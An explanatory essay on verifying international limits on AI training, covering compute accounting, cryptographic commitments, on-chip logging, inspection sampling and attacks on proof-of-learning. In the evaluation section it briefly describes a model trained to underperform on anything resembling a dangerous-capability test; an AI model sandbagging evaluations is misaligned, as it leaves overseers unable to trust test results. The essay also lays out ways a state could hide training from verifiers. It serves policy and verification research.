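# Technical governance research as a bottleneck for international AI agreements: the case of verifying training runs through hardware

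## What a rule on AI training would have to check

Technical AI governance is the field that builds and analyses tools for measuring AI systems, securing them, and checking whether a company or country keeps the rules it has accepted. This checking is called verification, as in nuclear arms control. It matters most between rivals, because a government that limits its own AI developers is at a disadvantage if the other side signs the same limit and secretly ignores it. Neither government is likely to accept a limit that it cannot check.

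Many of the tools for such checks do not exist yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by employees of the leading AI companies, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 1,134 employees signed it on 28 July. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

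The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though Amodei did six weeks or so later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* takes "pacing" to mean somehow slowing progress toward fully automated AI research and development. By the time they wrote, the list had passed 1,300 names, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories were still a small minority of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count that puts them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. They also did not agree on what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who signed without knowing what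 form the tools should take, and a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than a panic. The statement is therefore decent evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, but it is almost no evidence about what the tools would be.

### Provers, verifiers and what they argue over

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might one day want to check. A state might have to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, disclose how much computation went into each, stop developing a model whose risks nobody can manage, or share access to its best models with other countries. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the problem of checking these rules is the same, which is to establish which models, data and code a party really used on its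 large computers. Inspectors can then apply the appropriate tests.

Research on verifying training runs borrows two terms from computer security. The *prover* owns the hardware and claims to comply, and the *verifier* checks the claim. A prover can be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory, and a verifier can be another government or a third party. The verifier has to check that declared compute, meaning the chips and uses the prover has reported, was used as the prover says. It also has to check for undeclared compute, which could be chips the prover has not reported or unreported use of known chips. A prover that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easier to beat, so a strong check on one kind of compute does not make up for a weak check on the other.

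The verifier also has to become confident about a company's models, training data and code without getting a copy of them, which makes the problem much harder than ordinary auditing. All three are among the company's most valuable secrets, and some are state secrets too.

### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), often hundreds of billions of numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those numbers. For a language model, it begins with *pre-training*, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text of trillions of tokens, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Usually *reinforcement learning* comes later, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program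 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question, without changing its weights. Training can also include inference, because much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating the model's attempts at a task.

The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Lawmakers have used this measure to set compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure a few months after the order, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry,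 Heim and colleagues, 2024). The European Union set a lower threshold. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

A FLOP count is a crude proxy for the capabilities people worry about. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to catch unless someone keeps lowering it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead, and pacing by *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as models improve, so it would reflect algorithmic gains that a FLOP count misses. But a verifier can estimate FLOP at least roughly from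 outside a building, while measuring perplexity requires a trustworthy way to run the model.

### Why the chips

Training a capable model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is hard to copy. Once someone has downloaded a research paper or a dataset, deleting the original does not remove their copy. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip can only be in one place at a time, and while one developer is using it, another cannot.

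AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Large training runs need thousands of them, which makes the runs conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking, and the halls that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Chip speeds are published, so a verifier can use the number of chips to estimate how many operations they could perform. Very few firms can make these chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, so a verifier could account for most of them by tracking what leaves TSMC's factories.

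None of this is enough to verify compliance. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer concealed underground when they wrote. A developer can also rent chips in a country outside the agreement. And finding a data centre doesn't show what runs in it, since a building full of chips serving chatbots looks the same from outside as one training a new model.

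### Two ways to count

There are two standard ways to estimate the size of a training run, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. The first starts from the model:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about twice as many, or four. This count assumes a dense model, in which every parameter handles every token; in a sparse model, only the active parameters count. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would need to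 train on roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

**FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is how fast a chip could compute if it never had to wait for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and it is always well below one because of this waiting.

Suppose a developer wants to do a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, using chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (close to the 989 trillion that the Commission assumes for an H100) at 40% utilisation. Each chip would deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 7.8 million seconds of the run. The developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use, the servers alone would need around 41 megawatts.

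A cluster of that size can be found. But the number of chips needed depends on how long the developer trains and how fast the chips are. A developer willing to wait a full year needs only about 8,000 chips, or half that many if the chips are twice as fast. A rule that checked only the size of clusters would therefore miss developers who cheat by training more slowly on fewer chips. The Biden order had a similar gap. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and, separately, computing clusters with a peak starting at 10^20 operations per second. The 32,000 chips add up to 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third of the cluster threshold, so a company could have done a reportable run in three months on a cluster it had no duty to report.

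Having two formulas is useful mainly because they rest on different evidence. The first uses facts about the model, which the prover knows and the verifier mostly has to take on trust. The second uses chips, time and electricity, which a verifier may be able to measure. If the two totals disagree, some computation went to work that the prover did not declare. Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on this kind of bookkeeping, which they call compute accounting. The verifier tries to match all large-scale use of chips to declared and permitted activity.

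Utilisation is the weak point in accounting for training compute. Suppose the owner of those 32,000 chips runs them at 40% utilisation but reports 30%, blaming slow cables. The owner has then hidden a quarter of the total, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a second model at 2.5 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To catch this, the verifier needs to know what utilisation the declared job should have reached on that cluster, and Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved research problems. The Commission lets providers' figures be off by up to 30%. That is a sensible allowance for a regulator collecting reports from companies it can fine, but between two governments that suspect each other, it would leave room for an extra training run.

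Someone also has to decide which operations to count. The Commission includes the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it throws away. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out exploratory research that produces only lessons for humans. That exclusion is reasonable enough in a law about the risks of finished models, but it would exempt much of the relevant activity from a rule meant to slow *AI research*, which is what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had in mind.

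### Fixing the record without revealing it

A verifier can measure how much computation took place by counting operations. To learn what the computation was, it needs records from the prover and a way to confirm that the prover has not changed them since. The standard method is a *cryptographic commitment*. The prover runs its data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and gives the verifier only the fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the file would produce a completely different fingerprint.

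*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, gives the standard form of a commitment, which is the hash of the message (here a file) joined to another value, normally a random number. A good commitment is *binding*, meaning that the prover cannot later produce a different file that matches it, and *hiding*, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file. Hiding requires the random number, because without it a verifier who suspected what the file contained could hash that guess and see whether the result matched the commitment.

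In a training run, the developer might save the model's weights at regular intervals and send the verifier a hash, or fingerprint, of each saved copy. Months later the verifier picks one, and the developer has to open that exact copy for inspection in a facility that both sides trust. The developer need not reveal the whole copy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how arranging hashes in a tree lets a prover reveal chosen positions in a huge file and show that they belong to the original. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies hashing to network traffic. In its design, a device at the edge of a data centre captures everything going in and out, and the verifier receives hashes rather than the traffic.

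A commitment does not make the record true. A developer could invent a plausible log of a harmless training run, commit to it, and reveal any part of it on request, and the fingerprints would all match. In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* could address this by showing the verifier that each step of a computation ran correctly while keeping the inputs secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a system that proves single steps of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes on one chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 10^26-operation run would take 32 million chips to keep up with the training. The verifier would need far less compute to rerun a few pieces of the record, chosen after the developer has committed to all of it.

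## The open problems that stand between a rule and an agreement

Rerunning pieces of a training record can show that a developer trained the model it claims to have trained, but not whether that model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the model on sale is the one that inspectors tested. Many rules that governments might want to agree on depend on questions like these, most of which researchers have not answered.

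*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogues the unanswered questions. Its starting point is that governments often propose measures nobody has the technical means to carry out, a complaint Reuel, Soder and others had made in a position paper about missing tools and talent. For example, policymakers in several countries want watermarks for AI-generated content, but it is unclear whether current methods would do what those policymakers expect.

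The catalogue sorts problems by what a government or an auditor needs to be able to do. It lists six of these capacities:

- Assessment: evaluating what an AI system can do, what risks it poses and how it affects society.
- Access: letting outsiders study models, data and usage records without exposing secrets or private information.
- Verification: checking claims about how developers built a system and how it behaves.
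- Security: preventing theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
- Operationalisation: turning laws and broad goals into procedures and standards that engineers can follow.
- Ecosystem monitoring: keeping track of how AI development is changing and what effects it has.

Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to four targets: data, compute, models and deployment. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets. Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Finding out what data a model learned from is assessment, whereas verification means checking whether a claim, such as "we trained this model on this dataset", is true.

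An international agreement needs several of these capacities at once, but they interfere with one another. Giving inspectors better access can weaken security, because an inspector who can examine a model's weights may also be able to steal them. Reuel and colleagues say that many of the tools they describe are speculative, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. Their catalogue also includes copyright and many other topics that a treaty on AI training would not cover, so a negotiator could not use it as a list of what to fund first.

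### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues start from the agreement instead. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear facilities around the world. In their version, a verifier has to establish four claims:

1. The prover did the declared work as declared. The model came from the code and data in the declaration, and the outputs came from that model.
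2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires. (A developer can declare a run honestly and still break the rule.)
3. The prover's declaration leaves out no large-scale work in its known data centres.
4. The prover has no large hidden stock of AI chips, whether in one building or scattered over many.

If all four claims are true, the prover cannot have broken the rule on a large scale, which here means using thousands of high-end chips for several months. However, a prover could stay under the cap at each site and still exceed it in total. If the rule caps training at 10^26 FLOP, for example, the prover could do 6 × 10^25 of undeclared training in a known data centre and another 6 × 10^25 in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest giving each check a lower threshold than the rule itself, for example half, which solves the problem but requires both checks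 to be twice as sensitive.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four claims on its own. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with taps on network cables and the other with sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

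The six layers need to be independent. If each misses a violation half the time, all six will miss it only one time in 64 if they fail independently, but half the time if whatever defeats one defeats them all. An AI chip and a separate power meter, for example, are independent in that a security flaw in the chip would not affect the meter. The layers can also protect one another. A state that wants to rig its chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might talk to the verifier.

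Six layers is probably a generous count, though, because some of them share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all work poorly against a small team of loyal, closely watched people. Network taps and sensors both need computers that the two sides trust to analyse the readings, so an attack on those computers could make both layers fail.

Baker and colleagues based their working paper on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. They sketch a plausible answer to every difficulty they found, but they expect a determined state to be able to get around the chip and device layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

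### Five rules

How much of this a verifier needs depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the verifier must check | What stands in the way | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP | No run went over the cap, anywhere | Ruling out hidden work; linking runs that belong to one model | Rough totals are possible now; tools that show what chips computed need research |
| Declaration of large runs | Each declared run happened as described, and none is missing | Detecting forged records; accounting for every large cluster | Rerunning samples works in small experiments, but not yet against a capable cheat |
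| Evaluation before deployment | The tests measure the danger, and the tested model is the deployed one | Doubtful validity of tests; systems that keep changing | Testing is routine; confidential testing has reached pilots |
| Limit on automated AI R&D | How much AI research AI systems are doing | No agreed unit of measurement | No dedicated tools; compute limits could serve as a proxy |
| Incident notification | The party reported every qualifying incident, on time | Showing that nothing went unreported | Legal duties exist; no technical check for completeness |

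A duty to declare large runs is about as hard to verify as a cap. Both rules require the verifier to establish that no oversized run, or no unreported one, took place, which means accounting for all large-scale use of chips. A narrower agreement would be easier to verify. Baker and colleagues note that if a developer only has to prove a positive claim, such as that it trained a given model on given data, the verifier can skip some of the four claims. The search for hidden data centres would be an obvious check to drop.

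Enforcing a cap also requires someone to decide which computation belongs to which model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects several ways around a cap from earlier research. A developer can train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below. A developer can also enlarge a model after training it, or improve it by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. Another method is to split a run into smaller jobs. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. To catch these methods, a verifier has to trace how each model was made from earlier models and runs, as well as add up operations.

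### Whether an evaluation shows anything

If a rule requires evaluation before deployment, the difficulty lies in interpreting tests rather than counting computation. The EU already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to see what goes wrong. Reuel and colleagues found that it was largely unclear how to evaluate models reliably, and that for some risks no evaluation existed at the time.

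The deepest problem is that testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to explain how to make a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way, since small changes in wording can change the result. Testers cannot try every prompt. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has roughly 10^94 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Behavioural tests therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

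Domestic regulators can tolerate this to some extent, because developers often want to know about dangerous abilities themselves. Under a treaty, a prover that wants to deploy a model benefits when the model fails tests for those abilities. The prover might put little effort into testing, or train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test.

An evaluation can mislead in other ways. The result may reflect the test's set-up more than the model. The test may measure the wrong thing, as when researchers take a high score on exam questions as evidence of understanding. A good measurement in the laboratory may predict little about what happens once people use the model. If the test questions were in the training data, the score may mostly reflect memorization.

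One way to check an evaluation is to deliberately build a small model with a particular dangerous property, then see whether the evaluation detects it. This is sensible, but it can't be used for abilities that appear only in the most capable models, which are the ones a treaty would cover. Another approach is to study a model's internal workings instead of its answers. Reuel and colleagues considered this largely untested in practice, and the evaluator would need much deeper access to the model.

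Secrecy makes all of this harder. A prover that sees the test questions in advance can prepare the model for them, but one that doesn't has to worry that the questions will extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues propose running the test in a sealed computing environment that hides the questions from the prover and the model from the verifier, and releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

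A bare "pass" is nearly useless to a tester who suspects the test was badly designed. Good testers look at the failures, change the questions and try again, but each round can reveal something about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this testing, since an operator can wipe the systems' memories afterwards. Both governments would then have to trust the AI auditor, which would itself need testing.

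### Whether it was the same model

Even if the evaluation is sound, the verifier still has to know that the developer deployed the model that passed. Reuel and colleagues outline a way to prove this using secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The developer loads the whole system, including the model and any filters on its inputs and outputs, into a group of enclaves, where the auditor tests it. The enclaves then produce a certificate that identifies exactly what the auditor tested, and the auditor files it in a public registry. Later, each answer the system gives to a user can come with its own certificate. If the developer has changed anything, that certificate will not match the one in the registry.

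This would be a real improvement on taking the developer's word for it, but all testing and all ordinary use would have to run inside enclaves, which takes a lot of extra computation. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that the weights in use are the ones the auditor tested, without revealing the weights, but they also require a lot of computation.

Constant updates are a bigger obstacle. A commercial AI service is usually a collection of models and filters, and the developer may change any of them far more often than anyone can repeat an audit. Any change invalidates the certificate, whether it fixes a typo in the model's instructions or removes its safeguards. Somebody would have to specify which changes require a new evaluation, and the prover and the verifier would have opposite interests in what to include.

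The scheme also depends on users who check the certificates. A company that uses a model only internally has no outside users, and neither does an intelligence service. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public AI products miss non-public uses, such as cyberattacks and unsafe research. For those uses, the verifier again has to find out what every large cluster of chips was doing.

### What counts as automated AI research

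Automated AI research is the main worry of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but a limit on it is the least ready of the five rules for an agreement. Baker and colleagues do not include such a limit in their list of candidate rules. The parties need to agree on what to measure before anyone can verify it, and each obvious measure has a serious flaw.

One possible measure is the share of research that AI systems do. This is closest to what people mean by automation, but the result depends on how a company divides its work into tasks and how much human involvement makes a task count as human work. A company could stay under a limit by having an employee approve every experiment without reading the proposal. The share may also be a bad guide to the speed of progress. If AI systems write nearly all of a company's code but its researchers still spend most of their time waiting for chips,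 the share could be high without research being much faster.

Another option is to limit the computation that AI systems use while doing research, but they may need very little. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10^14 operations per second, at two operations per parameter for each token. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second delivers that at 10% utilisation, so each copy of the model would take up about one chip, ignoring the computation for reading its inputs. A thousand copies doing research day and night would then need about a thousand chips, or 3% of the 32,000 in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. That could easily fall within the margin of error of a compute accounting scheme. And to know that those chips were being used for AI research, and not to write software for a bank, the verifier would have to see what the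 models were working on, which is among the things a company would least want to show.

The parties could also forbid models that are *able* to automate research. That rule would depend entirely on evaluations, which have all the problems above. Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have another weakness. Reuel and colleagues report that these benchmarks often lack a proper set of unseen tasks, so developers can end up with agents that do well on the benchmark and not much else.

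OpenAI's proposal to pace by perplexity would measure the progress that research produces, so no one would have to determine who did the research. But it would also restrict progress made entirely by humans, and it would detect a breakthrough only after someone had made it.

A limit on experiments is the version that a verifier could most plausibly begin to check, because research needs test runs and test runs use chips. Baker and colleagues briefly mention rules on algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute, as a burdensome way to gain time if the world needs longer to prepare its defences. Such a rule would restrict human researchers as much as AI ones, and would miss any discovery that needs only small experiments.

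Any version would have to work with fewer potential witnesses over time. Whistleblowing and interviews are expected to work in large part because it is hard to keep hundreds of people quiet. GPT-4's developers credited 287 people outside Microsoft, and the developers of Google's Gemini credited 1,254. As a company automates more of its research, fewer people need to know about a violation.

### Incidents that nobody reports

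A duty to notify other governments of serious AI incidents is fairly easy to write down, and the EU already requires incident reports from providers of models with systemic risk. But accounting for chips hardly helps to verify compliance, because a serious incident could involve a single copy of a model running on a few machines.

To check that a party has reported everything, the verifier would need some view of what deployed AI systems are doing. Reuel and colleagues knew of no model provider that had made its records of user interactions widely available, even in a form that protected privacy. When AI agents from different companies interact, it may also be unclear which one caused a harm, and so which government had to report it.

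Whistleblowers and journalists may be more useful here than any device. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use their findings to judge whether a government is complicit in a violation. A government should normally learn of a violation on its own territory before a foreign verifier does, so the verifier can treat its silence as a sign of complicity. The same reasoning would apply to incidents. Notification is also unusual because it is worth having even when the checks are poor. A state that reports honestly while its rival keeps quiet may suffer some embarrassment and perhaps reveal some secrets, but it hasn't slowed down its own AI industry.

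### How ready the hardware is

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has made the most systematic attempt to rate the hardware tools. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring how people use chips, verifying claims about that use, or enforcing limits on it. Ansari's paper rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring R&D, or speculative. It also scores how well each one suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty, and voluntary action by industry. The main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. These are chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits enforced by the hardware.

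The ratings are Ansari's alone and are based on published work. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, but did not consult a panel of experts or have anyone else repeat the ratings. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies may have unpublished work that is further along. The scores for treaty fit also take feasibility into account, which makes the two scales harder to compare. This probably did not create the mismatch, because it should have lowered the scores of immature mechanisms.

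The finding also looks weaker after a recount. Ansari singles out nine mechanisms as well suited to a treaty. Four are deployable or near-term, at least in a basic form: physical inspection, power monitoring, chip registries, and controls on chip factories and their equipment. Another four require R&D. The ninth, in which several governments must sign off cryptographically before a training run can start, is speculative. "Least mature" therefore describes a tendency with large exceptions. The more mature tools mostly find and count hardware, while the immature ones examine or control what it computes. The taxonomy also leaves out whistleblowers and interviews, which need no new technology.

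A tool rated as deployable may still not be ready for use against a hostile state. For example, Ansari rates software that recognises AI training from a computer's activity as ready for cooperative settings. It reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody had systematically tested it against an owner who was trying to fool it. Inspectors can already visit a data centre if its owner agrees, but they will not learn much about a training run by looking at the racks.

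Ansari concludes that time is short. Governments can insist on new features in AI chips only while a handful of firms make the advanced ones, and Ansari sketches scenarios in which that leverage fades around 2032 or around 2036. Ansari uses an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Work begun in late 2026 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034, in time for the later date but not the earlier one. These dates are too speculative to plan around. The four-year wait for new chips to replace old ones is a more concrete problem, but it applies only to features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers could fit some network taps and sensors to chips already in use.

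## Logging a training run on the chip and re-checking samples

The first full scheme for verifying limits on training would build the monitoring into the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out how a verifier could discover, within weeks, that a company or government (the "prover") had secretly trained a large model. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) Shavit assumes that the prover may want to cheat but will do so only if it expects to get away with it, so the scheme relies on a high chance of discovery to deter violations and does not block them.

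### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards, and each chip holds one. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) freezes the chip for a moment, copies the shard to the prover's own storage, and saves a hash of it in memory that only the firmware can write to. The firmware takes these snapshots at random times so that the prover cannot predict the next one and swap in other weights just beforehand. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

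Meanwhile the developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the code and settings of the run, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints (copies of all the weights saved at intervals). Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each one. Failing to produce a transcript is close to admitting guilt. Inventing an innocent transcript that leads to the same shard should be very hard, because a shard has millions or billions of numbers, all shaped by the training up to that point.

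To check that the transcript is genuine, the verifier re-runs a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, on a *trusted cluster*. This is a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The prover, which has already committed to the transcript, loads the files into the cluster. The cluster checks that they match the commitment, repeats the chosen segments and reports only "pass" or "fail". It can then check whether the run complied with the rule, for example by adding up the computation used or testing the finished model.

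The scheme rests on demanding assumptions. Every monitored chip must run only firmware signed by its maker, and chipmakers must sign only versions that take snapshots. A registry must list every chip and its owner, since a random sample is useless if the chips used in a violation are missing from the list. Inspectors must be able to enter data centres, or the prover must bring the chosen chips to a neutral site. The inspectors then check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit includes the search for tampering because hardware security experts generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and hopes that doing so would damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice.

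The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to set up, because neither government will want the other to supply the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The 2025 version rates partial re-running as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

Logging would also not cover every chip. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell that work from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running samples of the other work too, for example by repeating a physics simulation from one saved state to the next. This would extend the coverage, but the verifier would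 need to be able to run nearly any program that its rival runs.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *p* of the prover's chips took part in a hidden run, and that each of them still holds evidence of it. A randomly chosen chip is innocent with probability 1 − p. If inspectors choose *s* chips, they are all innocent with probability (1 − p)^s, so:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^s**

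(The formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, which makes almost no difference when there are many chips.)

If the prover in the earlier example owns a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for the 10^26-operation run, p is 0.032, and 71 inspections give a 90% chance of catching the run. Doubling that to 142 gives 99%. These numbers are surprisingly small because the run uses about one in 31 of the prover's chips.

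Training more slowly on fewer chips does little to help a prover avoid detection, though it would get around a rule on cluster size. If the prover uses 8,000 chips for a year instead of 32,000 for 90 days, each inspection is a quarter as likely to find a chip used in the run, but inspectors who return every 90 days get four rounds instead of one. The chance of detection falls only from 90.1% to 89.8%. Shavit finds that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance by less than 5%.

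Emptying the chips is a much better strategy for the prover. If only a share *q* of the guilty chips still hold evidence when inspectors arrive, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^s, and the number of inspections rises quickly:

| Share of guilty chips still holding evidence | Inspections for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71 |
| 95% | 75 |
| 50% | 143 |
| 10% | 719 |
| 1% | 7,195 |
| None | No number is enough |

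Some loss is inevitable even if nobody cheats. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that has worked on the run for 30 days has a 5% chance of having logged nothing (the second row). The lower rows require the prover to erase logs or replace chips without leaving a trace, since a broken seal or a wrong serial number would already expose the tampering to an inspector. Wiping a whole log is also risky, because a chip in constant use for 90 days has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having logged nothing.

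Advance notice matters more than any of these numbers. A random sample of 71 chips will contain, on average, two or three that were used in the prohibited run. If the prover learns which chips the inspectors have chosen a few days before they come, it only has to clean or swap those two or three, instead of cleaning 32,000. Inspectors therefore need to get the chips soon after choosing them. Alternatively, Shavit proposes that each chip send its hash to a server the verifier trusts and wait for a receipt before resuming work. Wiping the chip would then achieve nothing, but the owner of a high-security data centre may refuse to connect its chips to an outside server.

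Sampling works best against the largest runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections, or nearly a quarter of the owner's chips. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, monitoring all of them for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips a year per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, though the number would rise with the number of chips in the world.

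Two details make these figures a little optimistic. A snapshot from before a run reaches the cap is not evidence that the run exceeded it, so Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the cap. The verifier can fix this by monitoring for runs of half the cap. A government could also make several companies each contribute a few chips to one secret run. Inspectors would then have to treat all the companies as a single owner, which makes p smaller.

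### How well re-running exposes a forgery

Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for disputes in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The real owner saves checkpoints during training, along with a record of which data was used between them. A judge can then repeat some of the segments and check whether each ends close enough to the next checkpoint. The thief has only the final weights and would have to fabricate the earlier checkpoints and the data record. According to the paper's analysis, working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training does.

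But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by all seven original authors and one new colleague, soon showed that forgers could pass the original check with a fraction of the computation needed for training. A re-run never reproduces a checkpoint exactly, so the judge has to tolerate small differences, and some of the forgeries stayed within this tolerance. Others exploited the rule for choosing which segments to repeat. Fang and colleagues did not find a way to construct a different, truly valid history with so little computation. But they concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better mathematical understanding of how training works.

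These experiments used small image classifiers, and the attacks target a specific procedure that later designs have changed. For example, a verifier can choose segments at random after the prover has committed to the transcript. The more lasting problem is that a treaty verifier faces an opponent stronger than a thief. The prover did the training, so it has the true transcript and can alter only the parts that matter. It may also be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide it. Shavit therefore regards the treaty problem as strictly harder and leaves it unsolved.

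Shavit does see one advantage for the verifier: it can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. The prover would then have to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the trusted cluster, because a prover about to load its most valuable model into a machine will want to read every program that will run there.

### Testing claims about the data

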